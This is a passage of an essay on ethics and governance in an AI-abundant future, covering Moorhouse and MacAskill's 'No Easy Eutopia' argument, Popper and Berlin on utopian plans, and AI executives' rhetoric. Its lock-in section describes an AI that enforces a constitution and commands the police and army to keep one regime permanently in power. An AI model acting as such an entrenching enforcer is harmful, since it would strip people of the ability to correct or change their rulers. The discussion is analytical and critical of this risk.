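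The overcrowded mice are weak evidence about people in a solved world, even if that world also had too few roles, as a pessimist could argue. A mouse's main roles are holding a territory and raising young, and it can't invent others. People can create new roles, such as running a chess club, and in a solved world they could also move away. When the psychologist Jonathan Freedman crowded human volunteers into small rooms in the 1970s, he found no consistent harm.

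### The change nobody has tested

Sorting the evidence by what people gained or lost shows where it runs out.

| Group | Money | Recognised role | Useful work | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marienthal in the 1930s | Lost | Lost | Lost | Apathy, worst in the poorest families |
| Marienthal in the 2020s | Gained | Gained | Gained | More structure, contact and purpose |
| Refugees given work instead of cash | Same | Gained | Gained | Better wellbeing |
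| Unemployed people who retired | Little change | Gained | Little change | More satisfied |
| Employed people who retired | Usually less | Replaced by another | Partly lost | About as satisfied as before |
| Lottery winners and income-trial recipients | Gained | Little change | Little change | From no lasting gain to a moderate one |

Having an accepted place in society seems to matter a good deal, apart from any money that comes with it. There is much less evidence on whether people need to feel useful. None of the evidence here covers people who kept their income and standing but could no longer do anything that needed doing.

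The closest evidence is a laboratory experiment that lasted less than an afternoon. In *Man's search for meaning*, Dan Ariely and colleagues (2008) paid students to build Lego figures, starting at $2 and paying 11 cents less for each new one. Students built 10.6 figures on average when the experimenter put the finished ones on the desk, and 7.2 when the experimenter took each one apart in front of them. Nobody needed the figures in either case, so the experiment shows that people dislike seeing their effort undone, which would not happen to Striver's handmade house.

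Asking people how they would feel doesn't fill the gap in the evidence, because they have to predict a life they haven't lived. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, half of American adults expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% expected it to make them better. Even experts can get much easier predictions wrong. The experts whom Miller and colleagues asked about the American income trial overestimated how much it would improve recipients' health and exercise habits.

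Above all, every study so far has followed a few people in a society that still needed workers, so the results could be misleading in either direction. The refugees may have felt worthless partly because other men had jobs, a comparison that would disappear if nobody had one. But retired people may be content partly because their families still need them and a working society honours their past work, and that would disappear too.

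A larger trial would have the same problem. A government could pay every resident of a town for life and have robots do all the work there, but the residents would grow up knowing that the world outside still needed nurses, and anyone who couldn't bear feeling useless could move to another town and train as a nurse.

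## How a pleasant, abundant world could still fall far short

If people in an abundant world were perfectly happy without useful work, the world would be good for them, but it might still be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue this in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should handle the arrival of very powerful AI.

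Moorhouse and MacAskill's main example is a future they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live there at any time, on Earth or elsewhere, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, and bargaining has replaced war. Science keeps advancing, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most people would be delighted to leave such a world to their descendants. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that it would be wonderful compared with the present, but they doubt that it would be even half as good as the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

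### Measuring a future with a gamble

To say that one future is half as good as another, we need a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction in the near future a value of 0 and the "best feasible future" a value of 1. The best feasible future is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the ways they could go. The value of any other future F then comes from a comparison with a gamble:

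v(F) = p, if a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction

For example, someone might think a guaranteed common-sense utopia is exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. She would then give common-sense utopia a value of 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future a "eutopia" if its value is at least 0.9 and "mostly great" if it is at least 0.5. So anyone who denies that common-sense utopia is mostly great must think a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better.

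In their summary of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. Their intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, but they conclude that those intuitions are wrong. They still don't recommend taking such gambles. MacAskill explains in *Better Futures* (2025) that a person can think a gamble has more valuable prospects and also think it would be wrong to take it, because it risks other people's lives.

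### Flaws that nobody complains about

Most societies since the invention of farming have had some terrible moral flaw, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see it as wrong. People with very different values think the same is true today. Environmentalists point to mass extinction, opponents of abortion to over 70 million abortions a year, and animal advocates to tens of billions of animals living in misery on farms. If any one of these groups is right, a rich society can have a huge flaw that most of its members accept.

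Abundance would fix some flaws but leave others that the inhabitants of common-sense utopia might never notice. One is the treatment of digital minds. The description of this utopia rules out much suffering among them, so the flaw would have to be subtler. People might own digital minds as they now own software. These minds might be content but far worse off than they could have been. If death is bad in itself, switching them off by the billion after each job would be a catastrophe even if none of them minded. Owning conscious beings may also be wrong, even if they enjoy their work.

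Giving digital minds full rights could also go wrong. They could multiply much faster than humans, so if they could vote, they would soon decide every election. That would be a disaster if human values are especially important. But MacAskill expects people to give them too few rights. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he predicts that AI companies will train their systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them.

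The size of the population might be wrong too. Suppose the same resources could support either a hundred billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or ten trillion people with a wellbeing of 10 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is ten times better. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold, and lives below the threshold make it worse. With a threshold of 20, the smaller population scores 8 trillion and the larger one minus 100 trillion. Either choice would be an enormous mistake on one of these views. If people chose the smaller population, those left out would never exist to complain.

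A third possible mistake is about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is pleasure, others think it is getting what you want, and others think it is several things, including friendship, knowledge and beauty. At present they mostly agree on what to do, because health and money help with all of these. In a plastic world they would disagree sharply. A civilisation might fill itself with blissful minds that never learn anything or make a friend, which would be nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge are what count. Or it might devote itself to art and achievement when it could have produced far more bliss, which would be a tremendous waste if hedonism is true.

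Finally, people might divide up space badly. MacAskill thinks AI could make it possible to settle other star systems within decades, and that the most likely rule is "seizers keepers", where whoever takes a star system first keeps it indefinitely. That could give a few people control of nearly everything. Dividing space equally among everyone alive would avoid this, but would give many galaxies to people with no use for them and nothing to later generations. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of space untouched, while others would see a universe of barren rock as a lost opportunity.

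Moorhouse and MacAskill list many more possible mistakes. People might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. They might also care too little about the distant future. A society that discounted wellbeing by 2% a year would value a life 500 years from now at about 1/20,000 of a life today. It might then use up resources that could have supported far more people later.

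The paper doesn't say which answers to the questions on this list are right. It argues that for most of them, no answer is safe on every reasonable moral view. It also argues that utopia looks closer than it is, because people who get the one thing they thought they lacked soon want something else.

### Multiplying five factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that a society often couldn't make up for a mistake in one area by doing well in others, so several small mistakes might matter a lot. They compare the world to a person with good friends, a good job and plenty of money who suffers from severe depression. Although depression is her only problem, her life may be closer to an average life than to the best ones.

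To show how this might work for a whole future, they suppose that its value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. These could include how well people treat digital minds and whether they choose the right population. MacAskill gives an example with six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because one factor is 0.03.

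If the factors are independent, most futures do poorly even with only a few of them:

| Number of factors | Average value | Median value | Value at the 99.9th percentile | Share of futures that reach half of that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

With five factors, only about one future in 65 is mostly great. This figure is based on treating the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, although the essay's definition uses the 99.99th. Using the 99.99th percentile would raise the benchmark for five factors from 0.48 to 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures would reach half of it.

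These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society that reasoned carefully about digital minds would probably also reason carefully about population. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, the average value rises from 0.03 to 0.17 and about 13% of futures are mostly great by the 99.9th-percentile standard. Moorhouse similarly notes, in the discussion below the summary, that more correlation can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any single factor on average.

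The choice to multiply matters even more. If value were the average of the five factors instead of their product, about 69% of futures would be mostly great. Multiplying seems right for some factors. For example, beautiful buildings matter little in a future where nobody is conscious. But multiplying seems wrong for others, such as diversity. A hundred billion happy, free, very similar people might be a disappointment, but they would surely be much better than an empty planet. A flaw that can at worst halve the value of the future should have a factor between 0.5 and 1, and the product of five independent factors like that averages 0.24.

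The number of factors is also a guess. *No Easy Eutopia* lists more than a dozen possible mistakes and says there are probably others. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that hundreds of factors would make the expected value of the future absurdly small. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the summary, argued that if value were that fragile, fixing one mistake would achieve little because so many others would remain. He concluded that it would make more sense to focus on the possibility that value is sturdier. MacAskill replied that this is true with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five.

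The same critic objects that a model whose factors all lie between 0 and 1 cannot represent a future worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the galaxy. The objection is correct, and fixing the omission would make the average future look worse. The model therefore illustrates well how one flaw could spoil a future, but it is not evidence about how many futures are spoiled.

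### Demanding and easygoing moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also make a more general argument that doesn't need a list of factors. They call a moral view "easygoing" if it counts many likely futures as mostly great, and "fussy" if it counts very few that way. Whether a view is easygoing or fussy depends largely on how, according to that view, the value of a future grows with the resources people put to good use.

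On some views, of which total utilitarianism is the best known, the value of a civilisation grows in proportion to its size, so two galaxies full of good lives are exactly twice as good as one. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our descendants could reach about 20 billion galaxies. On these views, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, and a common-sense utopia around one star would achieve far less.

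People might also have to use those galaxies in a particular way. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that he was exaggerating, but they think minds very different from ours might have experiences far better than his. If the most efficient source of value were a certain kind of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, filling galaxies with ordinary happy people would forgo most of the possible value. Their evidence for such large differences is thin. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but intensity is not the same as value. Even without such differences, these views are demanding because they require using most of the reachable galaxies.

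Proportional views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be vastly better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people find that fanatical and conclude that value must have an upper limit, which we approach more and more slowly as we add good things. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a limit usually doesn't make a mostly-great future easy to reach.

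If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can change the total only slightly, because the universe is probably so big that it contains a vast number of other civilisations. Over such a small range, a curve is practically straight, just as one more pound is worth almost exactly as much to a billionaire as the pound before it. For any choice humans could make, value would still grow roughly in proportion to resources, and the view would be as demanding as before.

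Now suppose the limit applies only to the difference that humanity makes, and is low enough for a common-sense utopia around one star to reach 60% of it. Our descendants settle all 10^22 stars within reach and do well at all but one, where they create as much misery as a common-sense utopia contains happiness. If we count the limit as 1 and apply the same limit separately to the good and the bad, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad is worth −0.6. The total is about 0.4, so a mistake at one star in 10^22 has prevented a mostly-great future. The same fraction of today's global wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

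The result is less absurd than the fraction suggests, because that one star would hold as much misery as a hundred billion wonderful lives hold happiness. It is stranger that the good around all the other stars could barely offset this misery, since the value of that good is already close to its limit. If misery counts for more than happiness, or if its badness has no limit, even less misery would have the same effect.

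The problem disappears if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. One terrible star then hardly affects the total, and common-sense utopia is good enough.

| How the value of the future works | What a mostly-great future requires |
| --- | --- |
| It grows in proportion to resources | Most reachable resources, in close to their best use |
| An upper limit on the value of the universe | Roughly the same |
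| A low upper limit on the difference humanity makes, with good and bad counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| The same limit, with the bad subtracted first | Something like common-sense utopia |

Only the last of these is easygoing, and it has problems of its own. If happiness elsewhere exactly offset a million galaxies of misery, for a total value of zero, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the future mostly great, which is hard to believe. The view also implies that one plan can be worse than another even if it gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. And if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, a small risk of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a splendid one, which would make extinction look attractive.

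OscarD, commenting on the summary, suggested avoiding the first problem by multiplying people's average wellbeing by a number that grows more and more slowly with the population. One more happy star would then barely change the average, so it could not turn a balanced universe into a great one. MacAskill agreed that this works and said that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view, but he thought the other problems remained. Every theory of population has some unwelcome implication, so these problems are a reason to doubt the easygoing views but do not refute them.

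Someone unsure which view is right might average them. Suppose she gives a third of the weight to a proportional view, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and a third to each of two limited views, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53, just enough for common-sense utopia to count as mostly great. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that if astronomers found that the reachable universe was a billion times larger, she would have to give the proportional view only a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about outcomes of a known size. They prefer methods that give the proportional view more influence, though they admit that such comparisons are "very thorny" and that nobody has settled how to make them.

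### Whether contented inhabitants are enough

A future with a value of 0.00001 on this scale could still be a common-sense utopia, with all its joy and freedom. The number sounds bleak, but it means only that another future could have been much better. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse accepted that there was a "missing mood" in describing futures as fractions of the best. A common-sense utopia could still contain far more good than people have enjoyed in all of history so far.

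The gamble also requires that we can rank any two futures or judge them equally good. MacAskill calls this "a very substantive assumption". Someone could think, without being obviously mistaken, that a small world of human friendships and a galaxy of blissful digital minds are too different to compare in this way. For her, there may be no probability at which the gamble is exactly as good as the guarantee, so common-sense utopia would have no precise value.

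A simpler objection is that if everyone in common-sense utopia is happy, nobody has anything to complain about. This is most convincing on person-affecting views, which count only the interests of people who exist anyway. On these views, leaving distant galaxies empty harms no one, so the small population is not a flaw. This removes much of the argument from scale, and readers who feel no regret about the billions of people who could have lived on Mars may well accept that conclusion.

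The contentment of a utopia's inhabitants is less reassuring if they were designed to feel it. A digital servant made to love its work would be satisfied however its life was going, and so would a person edited to be content. A defender of common-sense utopia can more easily ignore the galaxies it leaves empty than the possibility that its contented servants may have bad lives.

### Steering or bargaining towards a narrow target

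Even if very few futures are mostly great, people might still reach one by aiming for it. Hardly any ways of shaping metal would make it fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers worked out which ones do. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this comparison in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), but they think it unlikely that most people would come to agree on what is best and act on it.

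People now agree about a great deal, but much of it concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. They have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences in their views could grow as they do more, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Past moral progress is only modest grounds for hope, because much of it came from mistreated people speaking up for themselves. Chickens, people who never exist, and digital minds that companies have trained not to complain can't do that.

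Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, but people might not want to follow their advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for her partner. She may suspect that after countless years of reflection she would stop putting her partner ahead of strangers, but that doesn't mean she will give the money to strangers today. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. They estimate that billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

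The prospects look poor whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, they may be so strange that people refuse to act on them even after learning them. If there aren't, people with different starting points have little reason to end up with exactly the same values. Even two committed hedonists might disagree about which experience is best, and their disagreement would become enormous once each had a galaxy to fill with that experience.

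Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about bargaining. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority were total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share resources. Hedonists and people who value wisdom, for instance, could create minds that are both blissful and wise. AI could make such deals easier to negotiate and enforce.

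These deals work best between people who want different things. If two groups both want every galaxy, one for shrines to its god and the other for shrines to a rival god, neither has much to offer the other. Very rich people might all end up in this position, because after meeting their ordinary needs they would spend the rest on whatever they could never have enough of, even if that was only owning more galaxies. The critic of *Better Futures* also doubts the value of bargaining, because it matters only if the people with the right values are a minority with significant power, which the critic considers a very specific situation. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a minority of perhaps one person in a million might be enough if others were willing to trade.

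Trade also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, animals suffer even though nobody wanted that for its own sake. On views that give suffering extra weight, a few such cases could destroy most of the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in much depth, which leaves a large gap in the case for optimism.

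Bargaining could also fail for political reasons. A majority might ban what a minority values most, or a few people might gain most of the power. Discussing MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, OscarD pointed out that a small ruling group could happen to contain unusually many people with good values. But if good people need only a modest share of power to get most of what matters through bargaining, having more of them in the group adds little, while a group with none could lose almost everything. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had in mind.

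MacAskill now guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will on average achieve 5–10% of the value of the best feasible one. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1%, and he raised it partly because of the case for trade. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, by a Forethought staff member, puts the chance of a near-best future at about one in ten. Neither figure comes from a calculation, and MacAskill attaches "a big caveat" to his own because it leaves out the risk of futures with vast suffering.

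## Why aiming at a perfect world may be dangerous and what to aim at instead

If very few futures come close to the best one, an obvious plan is to work out what the best one looks like and aim directly for it. The philosophers Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin thought that such plans had led well-meaning people to do terrible things. Popper had left Vienna a year before the Nazis took over, and Berlin had seen the Russian Revolution as a child in Petrograd.

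### Blueprints that nobody can test

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper described what he called utopian social engineering. Reformers decide what an ideal state would be like, draw up a blueprint for the whole of society, and judge every practical step by whether it brings society closer to the blueprint. Working from a blueprint is sensible for a house, because builders have put up many houses and know roughly what happens when they move a wall, but nobody has that sort of experience with whole societies.

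Suppose a government reorganises its farms, schools, courts and currency in the same year, and then the harvest fails. The cause might be the new farms, the new currency or the weather. Because everything changed at once, officials can't tell which reform to reverse. If they had reorganised the farms in only one province, they could have compared its harvest with a neighbouring province's. Popper recommended this approach, which he called piecemeal social engineering. He thought a government should target the worst evils, reform one institution at a time, and be ready to undo the reform. He hoped the institutions of an "open society" would share the critical spirit of natural science, an attitude that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he called critical rationalism.

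He also worried about force. No experiment can show which ideal society is best, so people can't settle disagreements about it with evidence, and a plan that covers everything leaves the losers no room to live differently. A 1951 review, *The Politics of Democracy*, quotes his conclusion that such a blueprint demands "a strong centralized rule of a few". Every big reform hurts somebody, so these rulers get used to ignoring complaints, including those that would have shown them the plan was failing. They are also likely to die before the work is finished, and Popper doubted that their successors would keep to the same ideal. If they didn't, people's sacrifices would have been for nothing.

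Some reforms have to happen all at once. Sweden could not have switched from driving on the left to driving on the right one town at a time. But the Swedes knew exactly what they wanted, had neighbours who already drove on the right, and could count accidents before and after the switch. Popper's argument is about changes where people don't know exactly what they want, have no example to follow, and can't measure the results.

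Refusing to draw a blueprint is not much protection either. McManus (2026) recalls in *Utopia and the socialist imagination* that Karl Marx mocked utopians for writing recipes for "the cookshops of the future", but Popper still thought Marx was a utopian engineer. Marx discouraged research into how to run the new society because he believed history would create it, but he still judged means by an absolute end and was willing to sacrifice the present to it. A movement that is sure enough where history is going can apparently have most of the vices of utopianism without any plan.

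### Conflicting values and a prize worth any sacrifice

Berlin doubted that a perfect society was a coherent idea. In essays such as *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he argued that real values conflict. A judge who lets a young thief off out of mercy has been unfair to the similar thief she jailed last week, and more thought won't resolve that conflict. Abundance would end some conflicts that look similar, such as whether to spend money on a hospital or a school, but it wouldn't resolve the judge's. It also wouldn't settle whether a society should rescue the climber who chose a zone without rescue and then changed her mind in the crevasse.

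Berlin also saw that if people believe a revolution would make humanity happy for ever, hardly any number of deaths will seem too many. Suppose a leader expects utopia to contain a trillion happy lives and believes that a purge would raise the chance of reaching it by one in a million. On average the purge gains a million lives, so by this reasoning he may kill almost that many people to carry it out. The deaths would be certain, but nobody could know that a purge has such an effect, and a leader who already wants one will find it easy to believe that it does.

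This is a problem for anyone who gives enormous weight to the far future, including people who only want to prevent extinction. Their usual defence is that some acts are wrong however good the expected result. MacAskill uses the same rule to avoid recommending gambles with other people's lives. The defence works for people who keep to that rule under pressure, but the leaders Berlin had in mind, such as Lenin and Mao, did not keep to it.

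People also tend to dislike utopias. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky calls describing and debating them "pretty dead these days". In a follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia*, he explains that descriptions of utopia sound dull because nobody in them struggles, alien because they differ so much from the present, and homogeneous because it is hard to describe many different ways of life at once. The homogeneity makes them sound totalitarian. For example, if a writer mentions that the villagers gather every evening to sing, readers wonder what happens to someone who hates singing.

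Much of readers' distaste for utopias comes from the limits of description. Even a page about an ordinary Tuesday in Leeds would leave out nearly everybody who lives there. So the distaste is weak evidence that a utopia would be bad to live in, though it is better evidence that people won't vote for it. People seem more comfortable with a future that leaves the details to them. When Karnofsky had people rate short descriptions of utopias, one that promised freedom without mentioning happiness, wealth or fulfilment came third. But the others in the top five stressed plenty, and the freedom to do what you like arguably assumes plenty too.

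### The promises of AI executives

Hardly any AI executive has published a blueprint for society. Critics accuse the executives of something closer to what Popper criticized in Marx, the claim to know where history is inevitably heading. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) attacks tech "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

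In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Héctor Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined texts by executives and investors with great influence over AI. He was looking for an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, which he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine. He listed 19 people, then took two texts each, dating from 2017 to 2025, from the seven who had published most on the subject, among them Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen and Sundar Pichai. He labelled sentences by theme, gave each theme a weight of one or two points, and subtracted the points against the doctrine from the points for it, adjusting for length. For example, a sentence that presents technology as the engine of progress adds two points, and one in which the writer admits a risk takes one away.

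Ten of the 14 texts promised something near utopia and claimed that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024), for instance, says that in the future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now", and presents human history as thousands of years of discovery leading up to AI. A reader who accepts both claims has very little left to decide. A manifesto by Andreessen acknowledged no risks, and the other 13 texts acknowledged some but always justified them, played them down or offered a technical fix.

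The executives' texts differed in how closely they matched the doctrine. Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy scored strongly against it. Pérez-Urbina classes *Machines of Loving Grace* and a 2024 article by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as "Benign Techno-Optimism", because they combine very high hopes with non-technical remedies and deny that progress is automatic. But he wonders whether this milder style might also help the industry keep control of its own oversight.

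The study has several weaknesses. Pérez-Urbina chose the weights himself, describes his paper as opposed to the doctrine, and doesn't mention anyone else checking his labels. The scoring also builds in part of the result, because proposing a technical remedy for a problem counts two points towards the doctrine, the same as dismissing the problem. An engineer who answered a complaint about faulty brakes by designing better ones would therefore be scored as a believer.

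His evidence that the rhetoric grew more extreme after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 is thin too. He points out that four of the five texts expressing the most quasi-religious faith in technology date from this period. But so do ten of the 14 texts in the sample, so we would expect three or four of any five by chance. He also has no data on whether the texts changed anyone's mind.

The count of ten in 14 is still modest evidence that executives who write at length about AI often pair utopia with inevitability. It doesn't show that this does harm. Much of what they promise, like curing diseases, would remove evils that Popper would have put near the top of his list. The inevitability is more troubling, because people who think the outcome can't be changed have no reason to listen to objections. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, gives a single example, a conversation with someone who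 builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over humanity permanently. He told her that this wasn't the outcome he preferred, but that superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point".

### How a mistake could become permanent

So far, attempts at utopia have ended because rulers died, their children wanted something else, or foreigners invaded. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AI could remove these limits, so an order somebody chose this century might last as long as civilisation.

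He takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country won could still have settled much of what followed.

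The clearest mechanism is a constitution that an AI enforces. Suppose one government or alliance dominates the world and wants its laws to last. It trains an AI whose goal is to enforce them and puts the AI in charge of the police and the army, which by then are mostly machines. It stores copies of the AI in many places so no single accident can destroy them all. Later versions will learn and change, so it occasionally reloads the original AI to check that they still interpret the laws the same way. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

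Other technologies would help keep rulers and beliefs in place. Stalin's death changed the Soviet Union, but MacAskill imagines him uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design the next generation to agree with them, so they wouldn't need to watch anybody. A zealot could make his own faith immune to evidence. And once a civilisation had made nearly every possible invention, no new one would threaten the people in charge.

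Popper objected that utopian rulers would die before finishing their plans and would stop hearing complaints. But a ruler's death also protects everyone else, because a ruler who never died, and whose subjects were designed not to complain, could stay wrong indefinitely.

No one has to plan this from the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In a made-up example, a regime with a 10% chance of falling in each period has about a one-in-three chance of surviving ten periods, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If it instead uses each period to halve the risk in the next, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of never falling.

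MacAskill thinks events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, and that most of this will come from things other than extinction or an AI takeover. He bases this estimate on judgement rather than calculation. History seems to count against it, since almost nothing people have decided has lasted for thousands of years. He replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. This comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but not that ours will end soon.

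There is also a technical doubt, because the AI would have to apply its constitution to things the founders had never heard of. For example, it might have to decide what counts as cruel punishment for a mind that someone can pause and copy. Reloading the original AI wouldn't settle this, because it wouldn't know either. This might not prevent lock-in, but people could get stuck with an order that even its founders hadn't intended.

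The British Parliament of 1900 illustrates why lock-in matters. If it had been able to enforce its idea of a good society forever, women would still not have the vote and much of Africa would still belong to the empire. Most members would have been quite sure they were right, but later generations disagreed and changed the law.

Some kinds of lock-in sound attractive, though, such as a permanent ban on slavery. MacAskill admits that refusing to lock in any values might seem reckless, since fascists could take over later. The same technology could also make peace treaties binding. His argument is therefore mainly a reason to be careful about what becomes permanent, especially anything as ambitious as a perfect society.

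### What a government should do next

Critics of utopia still need something to aim at. Their proposals are easiest to compare by what a government would do under each one. Suppose a cabinet controls an AI that could run the country's hospitals, courts and tax office better than officials do.

| Approach | What the cabinet does |
| --- | --- |
| Piecemeal reform, or protopia | Lets the AI schedule operations in one region, compares waiting lists, and takes the job back if they grow |
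| Nozick's framework | Lets each town choose whether to use the AI, and protects everyone's right to move |
| Long reflection | Uses the AI to make catastrophe unlikely, postpones anything irreversible, and opens a debate about values that could last for generations |
| Viatopia | Hands over only what a later government could take back, and works first on safety, the spread of power and good public reasoning |

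The futurist Kevin Kelly invented the word "protopia" in 2011 and makes his fullest case for it in *Protopia* (Kelly, 2026), an essay published this July. He describes a protopian future as one in which each year is one or two per cent better than the last. If we could measure this, a society that improved by 1% a year would be 2.7 times as good after a century, and one that improved by 2% would be about seven times as good. Kelly doesn't expect problems to run out. Ships led to shipwrecks and cheap food led to obesity, and he expects AI to cause the greatest problems yet. But people's choices accumulate. Three hundred years ago most people could be a farmer or a farmer's wife, or perhaps a blacksmith, and their descendants can be chefs or web designers. He therefore advises doing what adds options, such as investing in science, and avoiding what removes them, such as war.

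In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill says this approach has a lot going for it but won't be enough, because governments would face many huge problems at once during the arrival of superintelligence and would need a way to rank them. For example, they would have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to become wiser and safer first. This is a little unfair to Popper, who did have a rule for ranking problems, which was to start with the worst suffering. But that rule tends to miss dangers that haven't hurt anybody yet. Trial and error also requires people to survive their errors and be able to undo them. A follower of Popper could accept this, and would have good reason to treat irreversible steps differently from others.

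Robert Nozick, who invented the experience machine, offered another alternative in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He listed many very different people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and thought that no single kind of life would be best for all of them. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can found any community they like, as strict as its members want, but nobody can force anyone else to join or stay. Bad communities lose members, so good ways of living emerge from many attempts without anyone having to design them in advance.

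This framework answers many of the complaints against utopias. Someone who hates singing can move to a village without a choir. It works less well for those who can't leave, such as children, or digital minds that run on somebody else's computers. People designed to love their community would never want to leave, so their staying wouldn't show that it was a good one. A village that made deadly viruses would endanger all the others, so the framework would need an authority strong enough to stop it. Nozick wanted only a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud, but in a world with very powerful technology, even that might require a lot of inspection.

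MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord used to promote the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and works out what the best society would be before doing anything irreversible. The idea appeals to people who think that most confident people in history have been badly wrong about morality. But everybody would have to wait. If one country or company settled distant star systems while the others were still debating, the debate might no longer matter much. Enforcing the pause everywhere would take extraordinary power, and whoever held that power might not want to give it up.

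MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager with no career in mind can still prepare for one by getting a good education.

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too:

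- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technological capability;
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition;
- the ability to gain from trade;
- very low levels of catastrophic risk.

He adds a provisional list of conditions that would help a society steer. The society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win, and make decisions in ways that help people get what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

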